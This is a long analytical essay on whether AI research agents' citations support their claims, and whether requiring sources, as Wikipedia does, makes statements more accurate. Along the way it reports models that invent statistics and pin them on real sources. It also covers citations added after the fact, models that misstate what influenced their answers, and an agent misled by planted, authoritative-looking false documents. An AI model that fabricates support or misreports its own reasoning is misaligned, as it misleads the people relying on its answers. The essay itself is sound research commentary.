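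Some newer research agents invent almost no references. *BizSage* (2026) reports that its business research agent invented none of the 894 references in 20 literature surveys, while two rival agents invented five and two. However, about 40% of the real references from one rival, InternAgent-1.5, came from unrelated fields. A link checker would pass all of these, as it would pass the French paper on the wrong beetle cited in the *Estola albosignata* article.

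### Fourteen models in May 2026

*Cited but Not Verified* examines whether citations with working links also support the claims they accompany. Researchers at the accountancy firm PwC had 14 models search the web and write reports with citations. A program then split each report into sentences, matched each sentence with its citations and fetched the cited pages. The researchers tested whether each link worked, whether the page was about the same topic as the sentence, and whether it supported the sentence's specific facts. An AI judge decided the last two.

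For each of the 11 commercial models, at least 94% of links worked and at least 80% led to relevant pages, but the share of cited claims that passed the fact check ranged from only 39% for GPT-5 Mini to 77% for Claude Opus 4.5. Newer versions were not reliably better. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 54%, well below Claude Opus 4.5, and GPT-5.4 scored 48%, compared with 59% for GPT-5.2. The three open models often failed to produce a report with citations, and the lowest fact-check score among them was 24%.

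The researchers also varied how many times two models could use tools such as web search. More searching went with less support.

| Maximum tool calls | GPT-5.4: claims passing | Claude Opus 4.6: claims passing |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 79% | 80% |
| 10 | 46% | 74% |
| 30 | 43% | 69% |
| 50 | 38% | 61% |
| 70 | 36% | 62% |
| 100 | 37% | 59% |
| 150 | 17% | 58% |

Relevance stayed above 92% throughout, so the models were still finding pages on the right topic. The paper's explanation is information overload, in which a model reading many pages mixes up which page each fact came from. That is plausible, but a model allowed only two searches may also write a shorter report with simpler claims. The table doesn't show whether the longer reports contained fewer supported claims or just a smaller proportion of them.

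A claim could fail the fact check because the source contradicted it, the source did not mention it, or the judge's verdict was uncertain, so a failure does not mean the claim is false. People reviewed only 50–100 of the judge's verdicts, and the paper doesn't report how often they agreed with the judge.

It is also unclear how much of each source the judge received. For the relevance test, it received only 5,000 characters, or roughly 800 words. The paper gives no limit for the fact check. If the same limit applied, a claim from the tenth page of a report would have failed even though the citation was correct. Such a limit could also help explain the decline with more searching, if deeper searches turned up longer documents.

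The way the program paired sentences with sources probably made the results harsher too. When a citation came at the end of a passage, the program assigned it to every uncited sentence before it, including any it wasn't meant to cover. The program also checked each source separately, so in the footbridge table, both citations for the sentence about the steel bridge and its cycle path could fail even though together they support it.

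The sample may have been small. The paper reports 130 queries, but success rates such as 93.3% and 96.7% match 28 and 29 successes out of 30, and no whole number out of 130. The results for Claude at 70 tool calls are consistent with 29 of 47 pairs passing. With so few pairs, chance alone could move the score by 14 percentage points either way. GPT-5.4's fall from 79% to 17% is too large to dismiss as chance, but Claude's decline is much less certain.

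### How much support counts as support

Much of the disagreement between audits comes from claims that a source partly supports. *OpenBioRQ* (2026) tested three recent open models on unsolved questions in biomedicine and graded 4,649 citations of real papers and other records. The sources fully supported 37.4% of the claims and partly supported 46.7%. In the remaining 15.9%, the model had cited the wrong paper. When a different AI model judged the citations, that share fell to 10.6%.

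A strict audit would give these models a score of 37% and a lenient one would give them 84%, though both may call the result "citation precision". *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026), a paper on training deep research agents, uses a lenient standard, instructing its AI judge to count a source as relevant if it supports "some key points" of the statement. By that measure, the county history that mentions the ferry but not its sinking would count as a good citation.

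### Where citations go wrong inside a system

A deep research agent often consists of several agents with different jobs, and information can be distorted as it passes between them. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (Hirsch, Wan and colleagues, 2026) traces each error to the agent that introduced it in three leading open-source systems: Nvidia's AI-Q, MS-Agent and TrajectoryKit. In all three, a searcher condenses web pages, a researcher writes notes with citations, and an orchestrator assembles the final report.

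Their method compares an agent's sentence only with what that agent received. Suppose an orchestrator has notes that give the footbridge's opening date, citing the newspaper, and its length, citing a council survey. It could make four kinds of mistake:

- *Hallucination:* it adds that the bridge cost £9,000, which nothing in its notes supports.
- *Reliance on uncited input:* it repeats a remark about a flood that was in the notes without a citation.
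- *Uncited output:* it gives the date but drops the reference to the newspaper.
- *Insufficient citations:* it gives the date and the length in one sentence but cites only the newspaper.

If an AI judge finds no mistake, the method moves back to the agent that supplied the information and repeats the comparison, until it finds a mistake or reaches a web page. The judge chose the same category as people did for 76% of the 50 sentences that both classified.

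Across 20 research questions, citation recall was 58.7% for AI-Q, 28.5% for MS-Agent and 7.1% for TrajectoryKit. In AI-Q, the researcher made mistakes in 71% of the sentences sampled and the orchestrator in only 31%, but the orchestrator introduced 85% of the errors in the final reports. Many of the researcher's mistakes never reached those reports.

The systems also failed in different ways. About 70% of the mistakes that AI-Q's orchestrator introduced into the final reports were citation errors, where the information was in its notes but the right reference was missing from the report. For MS-Agent's orchestrator the share was 99%, partly because its reports sometimes cited an agent's internal notes instead of a web page. In TrajectoryKit, which runs on a small model, 95% of the final errors were hallucinations, and the orchestrator often attached a precise, invented statistic to a real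 source. A reader who follows a bad citation can't tell whether the reference was lost or the fact was invented, and an audit that reports only recall doesn't show the difference either.

Agents were best at summarising one document at a time. MS-Agent's searcher made mistakes in under 1% of such summaries, while AI-Q's searcher, which summarised all the results of a search together, made mistakes in 62% of its sentences. The two searchers used different models, which may account for part of the gap, but the result is consistent with *Cited but Not Verified*, which found that support declined as agents searched more.

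Hirsch and colleagues then tried two simple repairs on AI-Q. One gave the orchestrator extracts from the original pages instead of the researcher's notes, and the other told it not to use information without a citation. Each raised recall from about 65% to 70%, but the standard errors were around four points, so the gain could be due to chance. Precision rose from 88% to 94% with the extracts and to 91% with the instruction.

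### Citation faithfulness

A source can support a claim even if the system didn't use that source to produce the claim. Suppose a model learned during training that the footbridge opened on 2 May. It writes that date, then cites a newspaper report because the report gives the same date. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, call this post-rationalisation. They define a citation as faithful only if the system retrieved the document and the document both supports the statement and helped to cause it.

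They tested Command R+, a model that the company Cohere trained to answer with citations. The model first answered real search queries using passages from Wikipedia. The researchers then took a short phrase that the model had given a citation for, such as "Emperor penguin", and pasted it at the end of a different passage, where it conveyed no information. They asked the question again. A model that relied on the content of its sources should have ignored the pasted phrase.

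Command R+ cited the altered passage 12% of the time when the passage was random, 57% when the model had judged it relevant but had not cited it, and 55% when the model had cited it for something else.

The abstract's claim that up to 57% of citations lack faithfulness goes further than the experiment supports. The figure is the rate for one kind of altered passage, not for ordinary citations. A relevant passage might also have partly supported the statement before anyone altered it. Wallat and colleagues also acknowledge assuming that the added text does not change how the model reaches its answer.

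A more direct test is to remove a source and see whether the answer changes. *ProvenAI* (2026) describes a model that was asked whether the film directors Scott Derrickson and Ed Wood had the same nationality. It correctly answered that both were American and cited the two right documents. The researchers then removed each of the ten retrieved documents in turn. Removing one of the two cited documents made little difference, but removing any of seven uncited ones changed the answer or the citations. This is a single example, and some of the changes may have been random, since a model can answer the same question differently each time.

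Zhou, Sang and colleagues (2026), in *Did the Model Use That?*, ran removal tests on a larger scale. They asked trivia questions that included a suggested answer from the user. If the model gave the suggested answer, they asked the question four more times without the suggestion. They classed the suggestion as influential if the model then gave that answer at most once, and as making no difference if it gave the answer at least three times. They discarded cases where it gave the answer twice.

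The model also had to end its answer with a line stating what it had relied on. The researchers scored this line by averaging two rates: how often the model credited suggestions that had influenced it, and how often it left out those that hadn't. Random guessing would score 0.50, and eleven leading models scored between 0.50 and 0.66. Nine of them credited at most 31% of the influential suggestions. GPT-5.5 credited 55%, but it also credited 23% of the suggestions that had made no difference.

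Zhou and colleagues improved this by training four open models on their own answers, with only the final line corrected to match the removal test. The models' scores rose from 0.49–0.80 to 0.85–0.90. Training a model to acknowledge the influence in its reasoning did not help, because the acknowledgement did not carry over to the final line, which was no better than chance.

### Whether support is enough

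Neither Wikipedia's verifiability rule nor the "according to" test requires a citation to be faithful, that is, to name the source the writer actually got the claim from. An editor who remembers when a footbridge opened and then finds a newspaper that gives the date has followed Wikipedia's rule. Readers can check the date in the newspaper however the editor learned it, so an audit that rejected the citation as unfaithful would be rejecting a good source.

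Wallat and colleagues argue that in law and medicine, readers may struggle to judge whether a complicated document supports a claim, so they need to know that the system actually used the document. But a system can rely on a court judgment and still misread it. Readers who can't check the judgment themselves would do better to have an expert check it.

The argument for faithfulness is stronger when a reader relies on a conclusion that draws on many sources. Suppose an agent decides that a drug works and then collects five favourable trials, ignoring three unfavourable ones. All five citations would pass an audit. Wallat and colleagues suggest a check that could expose this: alter the relevant information in a source and see whether the answer changes or the system turns to other evidence. If the agent still recommends the drug after someone reverses the trials' results, it did not base its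 recommendation on them. Rasheed and colleagues' measure of contradiction transparency would also reveal the problem if someone found the missing trials.

Faithfulness also matters when people treat an AI system's agreement as evidence. If the engineer suggests 9 May and the system agrees, he may feel he has a second opinion. Zhou and colleagues point out that he has one only if the system would have given that date without his suggestion.

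Auditors therefore need to test for faithfulness when checking whether a system weighs evidence or whether its agreement is evidence of anything, but not when checking individual claims. Requiring it there would penalise systems for using what they already know.

### What would settle the question

The audits all show that a citation from an AI system is weak evidence that its source supports the claim. They do not give a dependable figure for how often any system's citations support its claims, and companies have already replaced most of the models the audits tested.

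A better audit would begin with questions people really ask and save a copy of every cited page as the system saw it. Two people who know the subject would then read as much of the source as they needed and judge whether a claim's citations together supported it fully, partly or not at all. They would publish how often they agreed. They would also record whether the claim was true, as Oumi's judges did, and whether an unsupported claim had lost its reference or was invented.

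The people who judge an AI system's citations should also judge articles by human writers, without knowing which are which. If careful human work fails about 30% of the time under the same rules, as the biographies in *How Grounded is Wikipedia?* did, a score of 70% would put the AI system about level with human writers, which the score alone would not show.

To test the effect of more searching, researchers would have to keep the length of the reports and the difficulty of the claims roughly constant. For reports that reach an overall conclusion, they could reverse the findings in some of the sources and see whether the conclusion changed.

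Estimating how often a system's citations support its claims, to within three percentage points, would require checking about 1,000 claims, or more if many came from the same report. The people who checked sentences for Hirsch and colleagues took about ten minutes per sentence and earned $35 an hour. At that rate, having two people judge 1,000 claims would take about 330 hours and cost less than $12,000. Doctors and lawyers would charge more, but the companies that sell these systems could easily afford it.

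## Whether requiring sources makes statements more accurate

A claim's truth is a separate question from whether its source supports it. Google's AI Overviews became more accurate between Oumi's two tests while their citations got worse, so a rule that improves citations will not necessarily make statements more accurate.

### How support and truth combine

A system's accuracy depends on how many of its statements have support, and on how often the supported and unsupported ones are true:

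P(true) = P(supported) × P(true if supported) + P(unsupported) × P(true if unsupported)

Here P means the share of statements. Suppose, with invented numbers, that sources support 75% of a system's statements, that 95% of the supported statements are true, and that 60% of the unsupported ones are:

0.75 × 0.95 + 0.25 × 0.60 = 0.86

If support rises to 95% and nothing else changes, accuracy rises to 93%. With full support, accuracy is 95%, because one supported statement in twenty is still false. Only better sources, or better judgement about which sources to believe, could raise it further.

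The gain comes from the gap between 95% for supported statements and 60% for unsupported ones. If unsupported statements were also true 95% of the time, extra support would not change accuracy, and if they were true 98% of the time, it would reduce accuracy. The gap is still wide on hard questions. Claude Fable 5.1, the most accurate model on Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a test of factual recall in several professional fields, answered 68% of the questions correctly.

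In practice, the shares of supported and unsupported statements that are true rarely stay fixed as support rises. Suppose the system in the example writes 400 statements. Sources support 300 of them, of which 285 are true, and 60 of the other 100 are also true. If the system then finds sources for those 60, support rises from 75% to 90%, but accuracy stays at 86% because the same 345 statements are true. If it then deletes the 40 false statements that remain unsupported, accuracy rises to 96%.

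A sourcing rule improves accuracy only if it changes what the system states. A system that writes first and adds references afterwards can score better on every citation audit without correcting any mistakes. Deleting all 100 unsupported statements at the start would have raised accuracy to 95%, but it would also have removed 60 true ones.

### An early system with good evidence for false answers

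*Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* (Menick, Trebacz and colleagues, 2022) describes GopherCite, a DeepMind system that had to back each answer with a quotation. It passed a question to Google Search, read the resulting pages, and wrote an answer with a word-for-word extract from one of them. Human raters judged whether each answer was plausible, meaning a reasonable reply to the question, and whether the extract supported it. DeepMind also trained the system on raters' preferences.

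On a set of ordinary factual questions, 80% of the answers were both plausible and supported. On TruthfulQA, a test built on common misconceptions, raters judged the same answers once for support and once for literal truth. They found 59.3% plausible and supported, but only 22.4% truthful. If every truthful answer was among the supported ones, about 38% of the supported answers were true; otherwise, the share was lower.

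GopherCite answered "wings" when asked what drinking Red Bull gives you, and quoted a page about the company's slogan. When asked what firemen do to houses containing controversial books, it answered "burn them" and quoted a summary of the novel *Fahrenheit 451*. Raters accepted both answers, although they had been instructed not to accept an answer they knew to be false and their comments suggest they noticed the problem.

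Menick and colleagues explain that the format encouraged such answers. Hardly anyone has published a statement that Red Bull does not make people grow wings, so a system that must quote a source has nothing to quote for the true answer. The system did better on the myth that people use only a tenth of their brains, because published articles debunk it.

On TruthfulQA, requiring quotations made little difference to the share of answers that were both truthful and informative. It was 21.2% for Gopher, the underlying model, and 22.2% for GopherCite, which had to quote sources. Gopher scored higher on truthfulness alone, at 31.0%, but TruthfulQA counts answers that convey nothing as truthful, and Gopher gave more of those.

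A later experiment had a better result. *Verifiable by Design* (2024) describes training a small model, Llama 2 7B, to quote from high-quality text such as Wikipedia. The training didn't reward correct answers, but the model's truthfulness on TruthfulQA rose, as did its share of answers that were both truthful and informative. The paper attributes these gains to the model learning to rely on trustworthy text, which in the formula would raise the share of supported statements that are true. The model also became somewhat more likely to decline to answer, which would explain part of the gain in truthfulness but not the increase in answers that were also informative.

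### Wikipedia and other reference works

Wikipedia is the largest project that applies the rule, and people have been measuring its accuracy for two decades. *Internet encyclopaedias go head to head*, published in *Nature* in December 2005, compared Wikipedia's science articles with those on the Encyclopaedia Britannica website. Journalists sent 50 pairs of articles to specialists, who did not know which encyclopaedia each article came from, and received 42 usable reviews. The reviewers found 162 factual errors, omissions and misleading statements in Wikipedia and 123 in Britannica, or about four per article compared with three. Each encyclopaedia had four serious errors.

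Britannica called on the journal to retract the article, objecting among other things that nobody had checked the reviewers' complaints. Nature (2006) conceded this but replied that reviewers who did not know the source had no reason to be harder on either side. That is a good defence of the comparison, but not of the error totals. The blog post *Nature’s Wikipedia and Encyclopedia Britannica Analysis* reports a correlation of 0.574 between the two encyclopaedias' error counts on each topic. This may be because some topics are harder to write about or because some reviewers were stricter. The totals also include omissions, which requiring sources does not prevent.

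Later results vary with the subject. *Comparison of Wikipedia and other encyclopedias for accuracy, breadth, and depth* (Rector, 2008) compared nine Wikipedia history articles with Britannica and two American reference works. Wikipedia was 80% accurate, against 95–96% for the others. In a small 2012 pilot study by the company Epic and Oxford University, experts compared Wikipedia articles in several languages with those in rival encyclopaedias. Wikipedia did rather well on most measures, according to a summary by libfocus (2012), a library blog.

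The figure most favorable to Wikipedia comes from pharmacology. In *Accuracy and Completeness of Drug Information in Wikipedia*, Kräenbring, Monzon Penza and colleagues (2014) took 100 drugs that medical students in Munich have to learn, listed the facts about them that two German textbooks both included, and looked for those facts in German Wikipedia. Wikipedia included 83.8% of them and was 99.7% accurate. Results were similar for 50 drugs in English Wikipedia.

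However, the method favours Wikipedia. A fact that two textbooks share is likely to be well established, and the two German books shared only 55% of their material. The researchers didn't check Wikipedia statements that the textbooks left out, where an unusual mistake would be. Textbooks also made up nearly a quarter of the articles' own references. The study therefore partly measured whether Wikipedia agrees with the kind of source it cites, which is closer to verifiability than to truth.

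In *Detecting Corpus-Level Knowledge Inconsistencies in Wikipedia with Large Language Models*, Semnani, Burapacheep and colleagues (2025) detected errors without an outside authority by looking for contradictions within Wikipedia, since when two articles contradict each other, at least one is wrong. They drew 700 facts at random from English Wikipedia and had an AI agent search the rest of the site for anything that contradicted them. The agent flagged 44 facts, and people confirmed contradictions for 23 of them, or 3.3% of the sample. Allowing for chance, the true rate is probably between 1.6% and 5.0%, or higher if the agent missed some.

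One table, for example, dated the creation of the title Duke of Châtellerault 23 years too early. The man who received the title in 1515 was born in 1492, so somebody may have copied his birth year instead. In the researchers' larger collection of contradictions, more than half involved numbers, many of which differed by one.

The 3.3% is the share of sampled facts that something else on Wikipedia contradicts, not an error rate. The sampled fact may be the correct one of the pair, and the figure misses errors that nothing else on Wikipedia contradicts. Semnani and colleagues also give rates by subject, from 5.6% for mathematics to 17.7% for history. These rates are hard to reconcile with the overall 3.3%, since all of them are higher, but history's high rate fits Rector's finding that history is a weak area.

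In FEVEROUS, a collection of claims that people had checked against Wikipedia, 7.3% of the claims labelled as supported were contradicted by another passage on the site. An auditor could pass or fail such a claim depending on which article they read, and a writer could cite a real passage for either version.

None of these studies isolates the effect of the sourcing rule. Wikipedia differs from Britannica in who writes it, how long its articles are and how quickly people correct them. The German drug articles averaged 263 edits by 143 editors each, so their accuracy may come as much from the number of people reading them as from the references. Britannica's contributors presumably work from sources too, so comparing it with Wikipedia doesn't test the effect of using sources.

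Comparing cited with uncited sentences in the same article would not show whether requiring sources improves accuracy, because editors add citations where somebody has expressed doubt and leave plain facts uncited. In a fair test, editors would apply the rule to half of a random sample of unsourced statements by finding a source for each statement, correcting it or removing it. Experts who did not know which half the editors had worked on would then judge the accuracy of every statement, including those removed.

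### The same model with and without retrieval

Researchers can easily run a comparable experiment on an AI system by asking one model the same questions with and without documents. *CUE-R* (2026) reports such a test with Qwen-3 8B, a small open model, on 200 questions from HotpotQA, many of which require facts from more than one Wikipedia article. The model answered 22% correctly from memory and 58% with retrieval. Its answers with retrieval scored 0.82 out of 1 for how well the documents supported them, so here too they were better supported than they were accurate.

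OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes a larger comparison. Models wrote long answers about concepts, particular things such as places, and the lives of notable people, first without web access and then with it. Another model, o3, split each answer into claims and looked up each claim online. The error rates below come from two OpenAI charts, *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Disabled)* and *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Enabled)*.

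| Model | Concepts: without web → with web | Objects: without web → with web | Biographies: without web → with web |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (thinking) | 1.1% → 0.7% | 1.4% → 0.8% | 3.7% → 1.0% |
| o3 | 5.9% → 4.5% | 7.9% → 5.1% | 24.2% → 5.7% |
| o4-mini | 2.3% → 3.1% | 9.6% → 4.1% | 37.7% → 5.1% |

Browsing improved accuracy most on topics where answers from memory were least accurate. Without the web, more than a third of o4-mini's biographical claims were wrong, and browsing removed most of those errors. On concepts, o4-mini was already right about 98% of the time, and browsing made it slightly less accurate. The formula predicts this when unsupported statements are nearly as reliable as supported ones, although the change is small enough that it could also be chance.

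The grader makes these results less certain. It was one of the models tested, and about 5% of its claims were wrong when it could browse. It also checked claims against the web, so if a model repeated a false statement from a popular page, the grader might have found the same page and marked the claim correct. That would make browsing seem more accurate than it was.

Later models continued to improve. OpenAI tested GPT-5.2 on prompts like those in real ChatGPT conversations, again with an AI grader that could search the web. Its error rate without browsing was 10.9%, compared with 16.8% for GPT-5, according to stephenvantran.pages.dev's *GPT‑5.2* (2025), which took the figures from press coverage. With browsing, GPT-5.2's rate was 5.8%. These rates are higher than those in the table partly because they count answers that contain any error, so a long answer counts even if only one of its claims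 is wrong.

All these experiments varied what a model could read, but none required it to cite sources or leave out claims it could not support. They therefore measure only the benefit of access to sources. To measure the benefit of the requirement, researchers would have to give the same model the same documents in both conditions and require citations in only one.

### Documents that turn right answers wrong

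Retrieval can also replace a correct memory with a mistake. Wang, Chu and colleagues (2026), in *MisleadQA*, measured how often this happens, using 959 multiple-choice questions and six open models. One group of questions asked for a state's minimum wage on a given date. California's was $9 an hour on 1 January 2015 and $10 a year later. For a question about 2015, the researchers would prepare three passages:

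- The *correct* passage gives $9 for 2015.
- The *false* passage gives $10 for 2015.
- The *misplaced* passage gives $10 for 2016, which is true but does not answer the question.

When models had answered a question correctly with no passage, reading the false passage made them switch to its wrong answer in 75.4% of cases. The misplaced passage had the same effect in 29.3% of cases, even though it openly stated its date, place or subject.

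Adding the correct passage reduced the second figure to 0.9%. The false passage still misled models 21.0% of the time. The rate was 38.1% when the false passage came first and 3.9% when the correct one did. A model's answer could therefore depend on which page a search engine ranks higher.

These models were fairly small and had to answer with a single letter, without reasoning first, so the leading models would probably do better. But a commercial research agent has shown a similar weakness. *Is Deep Research Reliable?* (2026) tested Google's Gemini Deep Research by giving it misleading documents while leaving its web search on, so it could have looked for contrary evidence. The agent adopted the false conclusion in 54% of cases when the documents appeared to come from a high-authority source and in 8% when they appeared to come from a low-authority one. Documents styled as academic papers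 misled it more often than those styled as news articles or social media posts.

Preferring authoritative sources is sensible, and Wikipedia's editors do the same. It protects a system against obviously unreliable pages, but the system can still be misled by pages that only appear authoritative.

A page can make a model's answers worse even when everything in it is true and relevant. *CLADE* (2026) tested small models on biomedical questions, using pages that named only the general family to which the answer belonged. For example, a page might state that a drug treats some kind of infection without stating which. Models with 7–8 billion parameters gave more wrong answers with these pages than with pages that did not mention the matter. This was partly because of the questions, which also led to more wrong answers when the models had no page. But two of the models also declined to answer much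 less often, possibly because the partial clue led them to guess.

Even irrelevant text can make answers less accurate. Akimitsu (2026), in *Wrong and More Confident*, added an irrelevant passage to problems from a graduate economics exam and gave them to 38 models. The chance of a correct answer fell by 12.3 percentage points, from an average of about 50%. The problems required reasoning rather than looking up facts, but a system that retrieves ten pages to answer one question will usually read a lot of irrelevant text too.

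Whether retrieval helps overall depends on how much the model already knows. Suppose retrieval corrects 80% of the answers a model would otherwise get wrong, but returns only a false document for 6% of questions, and that in those cases the model drops a right answer three-quarters of the time. A model that already knows 60% of the answers gains 32 percentage points of accuracy and loses about 3, while one that knows 95% gains 4 and loses slightly more than 4. As models learn more, the same search results help them less and the quality of the documents matters more.

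### Telling a model to keep to its sources

Wang and colleagues also tried a rule close to Wikipedia's, instructing the models to use only passages that applied to the question and to choose "insufficient information" if none did. With the misplaced passage, this roughly halved how often the models picked the wrong answer.

Most of the improvement came from models declining to answer questions they had previously answered correctly from memory. That trade can be acceptable for an encyclopaedia, and Wales in effect recommends it when he prefers zero information to misleading information. Someone who has asked a question loses more, because without the rule the model would have given them the correct answer.

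The instruction also lowered accuracy when the model had the correct passage. The models were poor at recognising whether a source applied. When the researchers asked them directly whether misplaced passages applied to the question, they rejected only 62.4%. Even after rejecting a passage, they gave its wrong answer about a fifth of the time when it was the only passage they had.

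## Whether the rule works without people who check

An AI system that reads good documents and is told to keep to them will still attach some citations to the wrong claims, so somebody has to notice the errors. On Wikipedia, any reader can do this. Suppose an editor writes that a footbridge is 40 metres long and cites a council survey that gives its length as 14. The error may stand for months, but any reader who opens the survey can correct the number, tag the citation, or publicly ask the editor to quote the passage. Everyone who reads the article afterwards benefits from that one check.

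If a chatbot makes the same mistake in a private conversation, usually only one person reads the answer, and if that person doesn't check it, nobody will. If the reader does point out the error, the chatbot may correct itself, but the next person who asks about the bridge may get 40 metres again. This is the most serious reason to doubt that Wikipedia's rule would work for AI systems. The rule requires sources so that other people can check them, and a company can add citations to a chatbot's answers without having other people who check them.

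### Nobody behind the claim

Wikipedia's rule also makes whoever adds a statement responsible for defending it. The linguist Emily Bender argues that a language model cannot take on that responsibility because it does not vouch for anything it produces. *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021), by Bender, Gebru and colleagues, describes a language model as a system that combines words according to the patterns in which they usually occur, with no intention to communicate anything. Readers find meaning in the result because they are used to text that somebody meant.

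When an engineer states that a bridge opened on 9 May, people can ask how he knows, and trust him less if he is wrong. On Bender's view, the same sentence from a program carries no commitment that it is true, and neither does any footnote the program generates to support it.

Many researchers dispute Bender's account of what language models understand, and it is harder to defend now that models prove theorems. But the point about commitment doesn't depend on that account, because a chatbot that understood bridges perfectly would still lose nothing by being wrong about one. Wikipedia's editors, by contrast, risk a ban if they keep inventing sources, so the chance of being checked can keep them careful even when nobody checks.

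Fear of penalties doesn't restrain a model while it writes an answer, but it can influence the company that trained the model. Evans and colleagues propose holding companies responsible for negligent falsehoods, and a similar rule could cover negligent citations. Bender's argument is a good reason to hold companies responsible instead of their models. But a company faces little risk of a penalty for bad citations unless somebody finds them.

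### How often readers open a source

Piccardi, Redi and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Engagement with Citations on Wikipedia*, recorded how readers of English Wikipedia used references over four weeks in spring 2019. On pages with at least one linked reference, readers clicked on one in 0.29% of page views. The rate was 0.56% on computers and 0.13% on mobile devices. In 1.4% of views, readers rested the pointer on a footnote number long enough to see the reference. During the month, readers never clicked on 93% of the 24 million different web addresses that the articles cited.

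Many of the people who did click were probably not checking anything. Readers clicked references more than twice as often in short articles as in comparable long ones, and more often in articles of low quality. They also favoured references about births, deaths and marriages. Piccardi and colleagues conclude that people mostly follow references when the article doesn't contain what they want to know. But a poor article may also make readers suspicious, so some of them may have been checking.

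Readers also rarely check the sources of AI-written answers. Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* describes the browsing of 900 American adults in March 2025. They clicked on a link in Google's AI summary in 1% of visits to search pages that had one. They ended their browsing session on 26% of pages with a summary, compared with 16% of pages without one, which suggests that many took the summary as the answer.

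The 1% is approximate. Pew recorded at most three links per summary and collected the summaries some weeks after the searches, so it will have missed some clicks. It also credited the summary with any click on a link that appeared both there and in the ordinary results.

Readers of AI summaries thus seem to open sources at least as often as Wikipedia's readers, although the comparison is rough because people often use a search engine to find a website. The more important difference is how many people see the same text. If each view of a Wikipedia article has a 0.29% chance of leading to a click, the chance that at least one of *n* views does so is

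1 − (1 − 0.0029)^*n*

When an article gets 1,000 views, the chance that at least one reader opens a source is about 95%. If only one person sees an answer, and there is a 1% chance that they click on a source, the chance that nobody opens one is 99%.

The formula overstates checking on Wikipedia in one way, because a reader who clicks may open a sound reference and miss the bad one. It also understates checking, because Piccardi and colleagues left out logged-in users and anyone who had edited during the month, who are the people most likely to check. Even with these people checking, many bad citations remain, as *How Grounded is Wikipedia?* found in biographies.

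### Citations that raise trust without being read

Citations can affect readers who never open them. In *Human Trust in AI Search*, Li and Aral (2025) ran an experiment with a representative sample of 4,927 American adults. Participants read answers from Google's AI Overviews on subjects such as gun control, inflation and vaccine schedules, and rated how much they trusted each one. The researchers randomly assigned who saw reference links, and whether those links were accurate or were broken or made up.

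People trusted answers with links more and were more willing to share them with a friend. Whether the links were valid made no difference.

Because the researchers assigned the links at random, this is good evidence that links cause trust. But the effect was statistically significant for only three of the nine questions, those on inflation, civilian oversight of the police, and jobs that AI might replace. People in an experiment also have less reason to check than someone about to act on an answer. The links also had some of their intended effect, since participants who saw them clicked more and spent longer on the answers.

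Li and Aral also tested answers with coloured highlighting that showed where the system was more or less confident. The highlighting lowered trust, even when it marked confident passages as well as uncertain ones. A company that wants people to trust its answers therefore has more to gain from adding links, good or bad, than from showing where its system is uncertain.

A smaller experiment examined what happens when people look at the links. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) had 303 people ask a chatbot ten questions of their own and rate their trust in each answer from 1 to 10. Some participants saw no citations, and others saw one or five. The citations were either web pages relevant to the answer or random ones the software had found for someone else's question.

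Participants trusted answers with citations more, and one citation raised trust as much as five. The paper reports that even random citations raised trust, though less than relevant ones did.

Participants checked only 193 of the 1,976 answers that had citations, or just under 10%. Checking meant only holding the pointer over the citation number to see the web address. Even this limited check seems to have helped. Answers with random citations that someone had checked scored 7.55 on average, about the same as the 7.73 for answers with no citations. But people who look at an address may already doubt the answer, so looking may not be what lowered their trust.

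Citations also predict which system people prefer. *Search Arena* (Miroyan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) collected more than 12,000 votes from people comparing two anonymous AI answers to their own questions. In a sample of about 800 conversations, an AI judge classified each citation as supporting its claim, contradicting it or being irrelevant. Irrelevant citations predicted a win almost as strongly as supporting ones (coefficients of 0.273 and 0.285). In the paper's model, one extra unit of either, on a normalised scale, raises an evenly matched answer's chance of winning from 50% to about 57%. This is only a correlation, and answers with many citations may be better in other ways.

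Researchers seem to judge more strictly. In a similar comparison reported in *SciArena* (2025), scientists judging answers about research literature clearly preferred citations that were relevant and correctly attributed. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (Hou, Daumé and colleagues, 2026) analysed 12,249 of these judgments, made by 102 researchers. Answers that drew on a wider range of sources were slightly more likely to win, but those with more citations overall were slightly less likely to. In a second, much smaller collection of judgments, experts favoured answers less when the citation numbers in the text didn't match the reference list.

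These judges had access to the sources, and their task was to judge answers. A parent with a question about a child's medicine is more like the participants in Li and Aral's experiment. If a law required AI systems to cite sources but nobody checked the citations, it might mainly make wrong answers more convincing to that parent. Wikipedia's footnotes probably have the same effect, but an editor may eventually remove the bad ones.

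### Why Wikipedia prohibited AI-written text

Wikipedia depends on volunteers' willingness to check one another's work, and AI-written text has made checking much more time-consuming. Wikipedia's essay on large language models describes an informal social contract under which editors put enough effort into their contributions that others do not have to clean up after them. With a chatbot, an editor can produce a page of footnoted prose in a minute and leave other people hours of checking.

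English Wikipedia's first restriction on language models was a November 2025 guideline against using them to generate new articles from scratch (quoted in Willison, 2025). It did not cover AI-written additions to existing articles. Over the following months, more and more of the reports to administrators concerned language models, according to 404 Media's *Wikipedia Bans AI-Generated Content*.

In early March 2026, a suspected AI agent called TomWikiAssist wrote several Wikipedia articles and edited other pages. Ellia Lebleu, a co-founder of WikiProject AI Cleanup, proposed a stricter guideline. Lebleu told Adair (*Wikipedia editors adopt stronger rules against AI-generated content*, 2026) that an agent can work around the clock and so disrupt the site on a much larger scale than a person can, even one who uses a language model.

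The 40-to-2 vote on 20 March turned the proposal into Wikipedia's current ban on AI-written article text. The guideline on writing articles with large language models at first let editors use a model to suggest "refinements" to their own writing, but by 27 March the wording had narrowed to "basic copyedits", as quoted in Boing Boing's *Wikipedia bans AI-generated content* (2026). Quartz reports that translators must know the original language well enough to check the result.

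An editor who uses a model to copyedit or translate can compare its output with their own draft or the original article. For newly generated text, the editor can compare the output only with the sources, and reading those properly takes most of the time that the model was supposed to save.

The guideline could have allowed AI-written text that an editor had reviewed. The Slop quotes one participant in the debate who thought that almost nobody reviews such text sufficiently, although most people think they do. An opponent of a ban argued that it would just encourage editors to lie about using AI.

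The opponent had a point, because editors often can't prove that a model wrote something. The guideline requires more evidence than style for sanctions, since some people naturally write like a language model. It advises editors to consider whether the text complies with the core content policies, which again means checking the sources. Editors who repeatedly misuse AI can lose their editing rights, SiliconANGLE reported.

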